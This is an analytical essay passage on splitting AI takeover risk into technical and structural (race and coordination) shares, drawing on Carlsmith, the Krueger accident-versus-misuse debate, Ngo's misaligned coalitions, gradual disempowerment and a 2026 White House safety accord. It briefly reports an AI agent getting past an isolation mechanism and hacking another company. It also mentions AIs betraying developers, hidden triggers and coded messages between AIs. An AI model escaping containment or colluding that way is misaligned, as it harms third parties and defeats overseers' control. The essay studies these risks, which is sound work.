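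He also doesn't give separate estimates for a race and for coordination. Given his first three premises, the chance of takeover is 0.65 × 0.40, or 26%, averaged over both cases. If a race is 80% likely, many different pairs of estimates for the two cases would give that average.

| Risk in a race | Risk with coordination | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 30% | 10% | 26% |
| 32.5% | 0% | 26% |

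Coordination prevents no takeovers in the top row and all of them in the bottom one. Carlsmith plainly thinks coordination would help, which rules out the top row, but he doesn't say how much. He writes that an adequate response to serious failures would probably have to address at least one of three things: the difficulty of alignment, the incentives to use risky systems, and the number of actors able to take the risk. He doesn't estimate how much fixing each would help.

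The difficulty premise is itself hard to split, because it covers whether misaligned systems look attractive to deploy as well as how hard alignment is to engineer. His appendix implies that the premise has a probability of about 40% with strong incentives and 15% without them. Weaker competition could therefore lower the probability that alignment counts as "hard", even if the engineering stayed the same.

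Ferguson and colleagues discuss a medical version of this problem. A better diet may prevent some strokes directly, but it can also lower blood pressure, which changes how many strokes a later blood pressure treatment can prevent. A calculation that ignores this link can be wrong. In the takeover example, suppose coordination also reduced the chance that alignment counts as hard from 50% to 30%. The risk with coordination would then be 3.7%, not 5.5%, and part of the apparent technical share would be structural.

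### The missing estimates

Lee and Wu calculate that their method needs seven numbers for two causes and fifteen for three. The invented example used only six, because it assumed that a race was equally likely whether alignment was hard or easy. Without that shortcut, a forecaster would have to answer these questions:

1. How likely is alignment to be hard? The definition shouldn't depend on how much time developers get. "Hard" might mean, for instance, that a competent team would need at least five extra years.
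2. If alignment is hard, how likely is a race? Visible failures might frighten rivals into an agreement.
3. If alignment is easy, how likely is a race? Rivals who see little danger have less reason to hold back.
4. If alignment is hard and developers race, how likely is takeover?
5. If alignment is hard and developers coordinate, how likely is takeover?
6. If alignment is easy and developers race, how likely is takeover?
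7. If alignment is easy and developers coordinate, how likely is takeover?

The last four answers would have to use the same definition of takeover and the same deadline. The forecaster would also have to say who coordinates and for how long, since a six-month truce between two companies and a ten-year treaty would give very different results.

The questions about coordination should also describe a world that is otherwise the same, including in how competent its governments are, because more competent governments tend to be the ones that reach agreements.

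Greenblatt and Kokotajlo come closest to giving these numbers. Both estimate the risk with and without coordination, but each of their figures averages over cases where alignment is hard and cases where it is easy. If a forecaster has time for only two more questions, the fifth and sixth would be the most useful. Changing those two answers made the risk in the invented example mostly technical or mostly structural, and people who agree on the total risk can easily disagree about both.

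## Does it matter whether the risk is called an accident or structural?

Many people who can't put a percentage on the structural part of takeover risk still sort the risk into accident or misuse, the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised in 2019. Takeover by misaligned AI then counts as an accident, because its developers didn't want it. David Krueger argued in a 2023 post, *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), that this way of talking does harm. His post started a long argument among AI safety researchers, partly about the meaning of "accident" and partly about who has to change their behaviour.

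### Krueger's complaint

Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and compares it to climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and ignore the harm to others, which he thinks is the default for any technology with large externalities unless governments regulate it. He thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of doing so for a large personal benefit.

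Krueger rejects the word "misuse" because it suggests that someone set out to cause harm and succeeded. He also rejects "accident" because it suggests that nobody could have predicted the result. He argues that this excuses people who should have known better, and that some of them almost certainly did know better.

His idea of structural risk covers much more than racing. It also includes a selfish monopolist who ignores the danger to the public, so an agreement between rivals to stop racing would leave part of the risk in place. Someone could agree that most of the risk is structural and still expect liability law to reduce it more than a treaty would.

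Krueger adds that even Yudkowsky's stories of doom are full of racing and of teams that talk themselves into cutting corners. Soares's 2021 examples fit that description. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect careful builders to fail too, so their stories can include a race without depending on it.

In the comments on the post, Krueger wrote that an agreement never to create AGI would be significantly easier to reach than an agreement to wait until it is safe. He is right that Yudkowsky's stories depend on a failure to coordinate if the alternative is a permanent ban, but they mostly don't if the alternative is only a slowdown.

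### What the word "accident" implies

Several researchers replied that calling a risk an "accident" doesn't excuse anyone. John Wentworth said he associates the word with a painfully obvious risk that nobody dealt with, which is how he understands most industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes pointed to Three Mile Island. President Carter's commission on the nuclear plant had "accident" in its name, and its report still assigned plenty of blame.

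Another commenter agreed with Krueger and noted that road safety specialists are giving up the word "accident". (The NTSB's report on the Uber crash has "collision" in its title.) Krueger's evidence was that every written use of the two terms he could recall, apart from pieces that mention structural risk, treated them as the only options. Byrnes still found Krueger's interpretation of "accident" bizarre, but accepted that other people might share it and promised to explain himself more carefully.

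Rohin Shah, who later led the work on Google DeepMind's safety plan, argued that "structural" is the word that removes blame, because it sounds as if the situation was at fault rather than any particular person or company. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" was often the better description. He worried that without it people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

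Shah and Krueger can both be right, since one is discussing blame and the other prevention. A company can yield to a bad incentive and still deserve blame. Uber's managers, for example, could have put a second operator back in every car before the crash.

### Did the developers want it?

Byrnes and Rob Bensinger defended the distinction on other grounds. Byrnes wanted a way to distinguish cases where an AI kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from cases where those people wanted it to. He finds that newcomers keep assuming he means the second kind, even after he has explained many times that he means the first. Bensinger counts a would-be dictator's failure to align an AI as an accident, because the dictator's intentions make no difference once the system is out of control.

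Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that developers seek an outcome, or only that they know it is a predictable result of what they are doing. He wrote that a known side effect isn't an accident.

Lawyers distinguish several cases between misuse and accident. People can intend a harm, act knowing it is a practically certain side effect, knowingly risk it (recklessness), or miss a danger they should have noticed (negligence). Only harm outside these categories is a pure accident. In Carlsmith's terms, a developer who deploys a system it suspects of seeking power is reckless, and one that barely tested the system is negligent. One that tested thoroughly but was fooled by a very capable deception may be neither. This scale is more informative than a choice between accident and misuse, but it describes only what people knew and intended, so it doesn't distinguish a reckless developer racing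 a rival from one that simply wants the money.

Many of these descriptions can fit OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the agent got past an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months earlier. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks.

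There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the system to attack another company, so the hack was an accident in Byrnes's sense. If the Times is right, the company also had reason to know better, as Krueger would expect. The hurry suggests pressure, but the emails, as Duball describes them, don't establish that the pressure came from competitors. Clarke's later view that malice, incompetence and incentives usually mix fits the case better than any one label, even if malice played no part.

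By the end of the discussion, Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy for existential risk. He imagined a war in which each side's AI does what its generals want and the fighting kills everyone, which he thought was neither. He still wanted a name for cases where an AI does things its designers never wanted. Takeover estimates use roughly that category, which doesn't specify whether the designers were careful, careless or in a race.

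### Should misuse and misalignment be one category?

In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo (2024) suggested dropping another distinction, the one between misuse and misalignment. He argued that the two will become hard to tell apart as AI systems turn from tools into agents, because misusing an agent will mostly mean telling it to do something harmful on its own. After that instruction, it will behave much like an agent that chose the same goal unprompted.

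Ngo also argued that the same technical work helps against both. The infrastructure for monitoring an AI overlaps with that for monitoring its users. Detecting a system that behaves well until the right moment to betray its developers is much the same problem as detecting one in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger. A coded message that makes one AI misbehave on behalf of another resembles a jailbreak, except that humans usually write jailbreaks.

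He thought that, for governments, it matters more who has the AI. People who worry about terrorists building biological weapons may want to restrict openly available models. But states have built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have advanced AI whether or not anyone publishes it. People who worry mainly about states might therefore favour open models, because these would help everyone else defend themselves. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that runs throughout a major military.

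Ngo's replacement is the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders often won't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge.

That may well be true for someone trying to stop such a group, but it is less true for someone deciding what research to fund. A method that made every AI obey its owner would prevent takeovers by misaligned AI, but could make a dictator's coup easier. *Misalignment or misuse?* warns of this kind of danger from aligned systems, and a single probability for all misaligned coalitions would hide that danger.

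Ngo's focus on the size of these groups is more helpful for thinking about competition. Small groups become more dangerous when many people have powerful AI, and large groups become more dangerous when only a few people do. A treaty that left two governments in charge of all advanced AI would reduce the danger from small groups and increase the danger from large ones.

### Where a survey counts a takeover

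Categories also affect what people conclude from survey results. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. They received 75 responses. The scenario descriptions here are shortened.

| Scenario | What happens |
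|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking AI | Developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and humans lose all of theirs |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about, and humans lose some influence permanently |
| War | AI helps to bring about a catastrophic war between humans |
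| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe outside such a war |
| Other | Anything else |

The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The median respondent gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI a combined 50%.

None of the scenarios is a race between developers. If two companies rushed out a system that took over the world, a respondent would classify the takeover under superintelligence or influence-seeking AI, along with takeovers that a careful developer with no competitors would have caused. War is the only scenario that requires conflict between groups of people, so a reader who wants to know how much structural causes matter might look only at war and miss the takeovers caused by racing.

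Suppose a respondent gives 50% to the three misalignment scenarios, 15% to war, 10% to misuse and 25% to other causes, and believes that four fifths of the misalignment catastrophes would not happen without a race. Rivalry is then necessary for 40 of the 50 percentage points for misalignment and all 15 for war. The total is at least 55%, but the published answers would show only the 15% for war.

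Clarke, Carlier and Schuett avoided this mistake. They acknowledged problems with treating the scenarios as mutually exclusive, called the results "signposts", and explained that they had asked what would go wrong, not what would prevent it. Their definition of an AI catastrophe covers any that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, so failures of governance could be a cause in every scenario. The respondents also disagreed so much that the medians deserve little weight. Each scenario received a probability of 70% or more from at least one respondent.

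Lists of risks can have the same effect. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a separate entry for gradual loss of control, which it attributes to many AI systems and to growing structural weakness in society. A reader could easily infer that structure matters less for the other entries. If either better alignment or a truce would have prevented a takeover, an analyst applying the test in Google DeepMind's safety plan would classify it as misalignment alone, unless they remembered that the plan's categories overlap.

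Researchers could avoid the problem by asking survey respondents both how likely each scenario is and how likely it would be if the leading developers had no close rivals.

### Harm without a takeover

Takeover estimates leave out some structural harms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI tries to seize power.

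Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, and they need officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order. If AI does nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, these reasons to keep people satisfied weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

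Competition drives the process, because companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to companies that let AI make the decisions, and countries that insist on supervision risk falling behind other countries. People might still get richer for a while, through investments or government payments, but have less and less say. In the worst case, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. All of this could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

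Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to correct another often moves the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost their job, citizens keep an income but come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, does not require any AI to seek power, so it is not part of Carlsmith's 5% estimate and does not count as takeover by misaligned AI. It is still one of the clearest examples of structural risk, because they argue that aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it.

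The amount of risk this leaves out is very uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave an "additional 50%" chance to humanity gradually handing over control to AGI and then dying out, perhaps through pollution or armed conflict. If he is right, most takeover estimates omit a larger danger than the one they measure. But his figure is a personal judgement, as the takeover estimates are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress while people lose influence. If the upheaval disrupted the economy enough to slow AI progress, people might have time to recover some of that influence.

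Leaving out gradual disempowerment can change which remedy looks best. Suppose takeover has a 20% chance and, if it doesn't happen, gradual disempowerment has a 30% chance. Perfect alignment would prevent every takeover but wouldn't change the 30% figure. Broad coordination would halve both chances.

| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 24% | 44% |
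| Perfect alignment | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Broad coordination | 10% | 13.5% | 23.5% |

Alignment lowers the risk of takeover by 20 percentage points and coordination lowers it by 10, so someone who looks only at takeover will prefer alignment. But coordination lowers the combined risk of takeover and gradual disempowerment by 20.5 points, while alignment lowers it by only 14, because some of the futures in which alignment prevents takeover end in gradual disempowerment instead.

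These numbers are invented, and the coordination they assume is very demanding. An agreement between a few AI developers could delay dangerous systems, but it wouldn't stop millions of employers from replacing workers with the systems that already exist. Kulveit and colleagues want countries to adopt limits on AI's influence together, because otherwise the countries that keep humans in charge could become the weakest.

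### Does the label change the remedy?

Calling takeover an accident or a structural risk doesn't settle whether to respond with better engineering or with treaties and laws. Engineering can weaken the incentives that make the risk structural, and an agreement may give engineers enough time to prevent an accident.

*Racing to the Precipice* can illustrate the first effect with a small change. The earlier example with five completely hostile teams, which had a 60% chance of disaster, assumed that each unit of safety costs a full unit of speed. Let k be the speed that a unit of safety costs. A team then gains only k times as much from cutting corners, and the safety level becomes

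s = μ / (e × n × k), up to a maximum of 1

A purely technical advance could solve a problem that looks structural. If better methods halve k to 0.5, s rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. At k = 0.4 or below, all five teams choose total safety, even though there are as many of them as before and they are just as hostile.

Byrnes and Krueger disagreed about whether coordination could also replace technical work. Byrnes had drawn a chart of what people need to get right, including a manual for building AGI safely. Krueger objected that people who coordinate well enough can do without AGI indefinitely, and he considered such a manual an incredibly ambitious goal. Byrnes thought people might delay AGI for a while but not forever, so they would eventually need the manual. He added that they could use it to work out which ways of building AGI are most dangerous,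 and therefore what to ban first. *AI 2040* is closer to Byrnes on this point, since its treaty is meant to give researchers time to solve alignment.

The choice between working inside companies and working for a treaty depends heavily on how much political will there is. Greenblatt and Larsen worked on both the draft for a single company with a short lead and the treaty proposal in *AI 2040*, so the two approaches don't come from rival diagnoses of the risk.

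In the earlier calculation based on Kokotajlo's figures, the risk was 15% with an agreement and 55% without one, and an agreement had a 10% chance. If work inside companies lowered the 55% to 50%, the total risk would fall by 4.5 percentage points. Raising the chance of an agreement from 10% to 15% would lower it by only 2 points. A political campaign would have to raise that chance to about 21% to match the work inside companies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of one such campaign, Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Whether donors should support it depends on what their money could change, which they can't infer from the label "structural".

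### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI in general). According to Deutscher, the accord calls for developers to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, put a dedicated team in charge of safety controls, appoint an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The companies had already adopted several of these practices.

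Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to dates in December. By the end of that month, each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee review by then. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

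Audits could help companies trust one another. But in the earlier example of two companies that can be careful or careless, trust makes them careful only if carelessness also carries a penalty. The accord might build that trust, but it doesn't penalize carelessness.

Courts might impose some liability. Duball reports that plaintiffs in a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack argue that the system's autonomy is not a sufficient defence. Duball also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks the risks can be reduced only through strong legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race. The accord includes none of these. It also leaves out Chinese developers, and the reward for being first is as large as before. After the meeting, Amodei spoke of working together to win the race and win it safely.

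The accord is somewhat more promising when firms make their decisions repeatedly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can sustain restraint more easily if they quickly notice when a rival speeds up. Reliable audits could also help Anthropic decide whether its competitors' models are safe, which is a condition in its scaling policy. But the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to delay if auditors find that a close competitor's precautions are weak.

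### Outside assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside assessors see more than the public can. With that access, METR's reviewers formed a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than they would have from its public risk report alone. A company that expects such a review has more reason to look for faults and less opportunity to interpret uncertain evidence in its own favour.

An assessor can change what a developer believes about a system more easily than what the developer loses by waiting. In the earlier example based on Carlsmith's model, a developer would accept up to about a 4% chance of misalignment without a rival, and up to about 15% with one close behind. Suppose an assessor finds new evidence that raises a developer's estimate from 2% to 10%. A developer without a rival would then hold the system back, but one in a close race would still deploy it.
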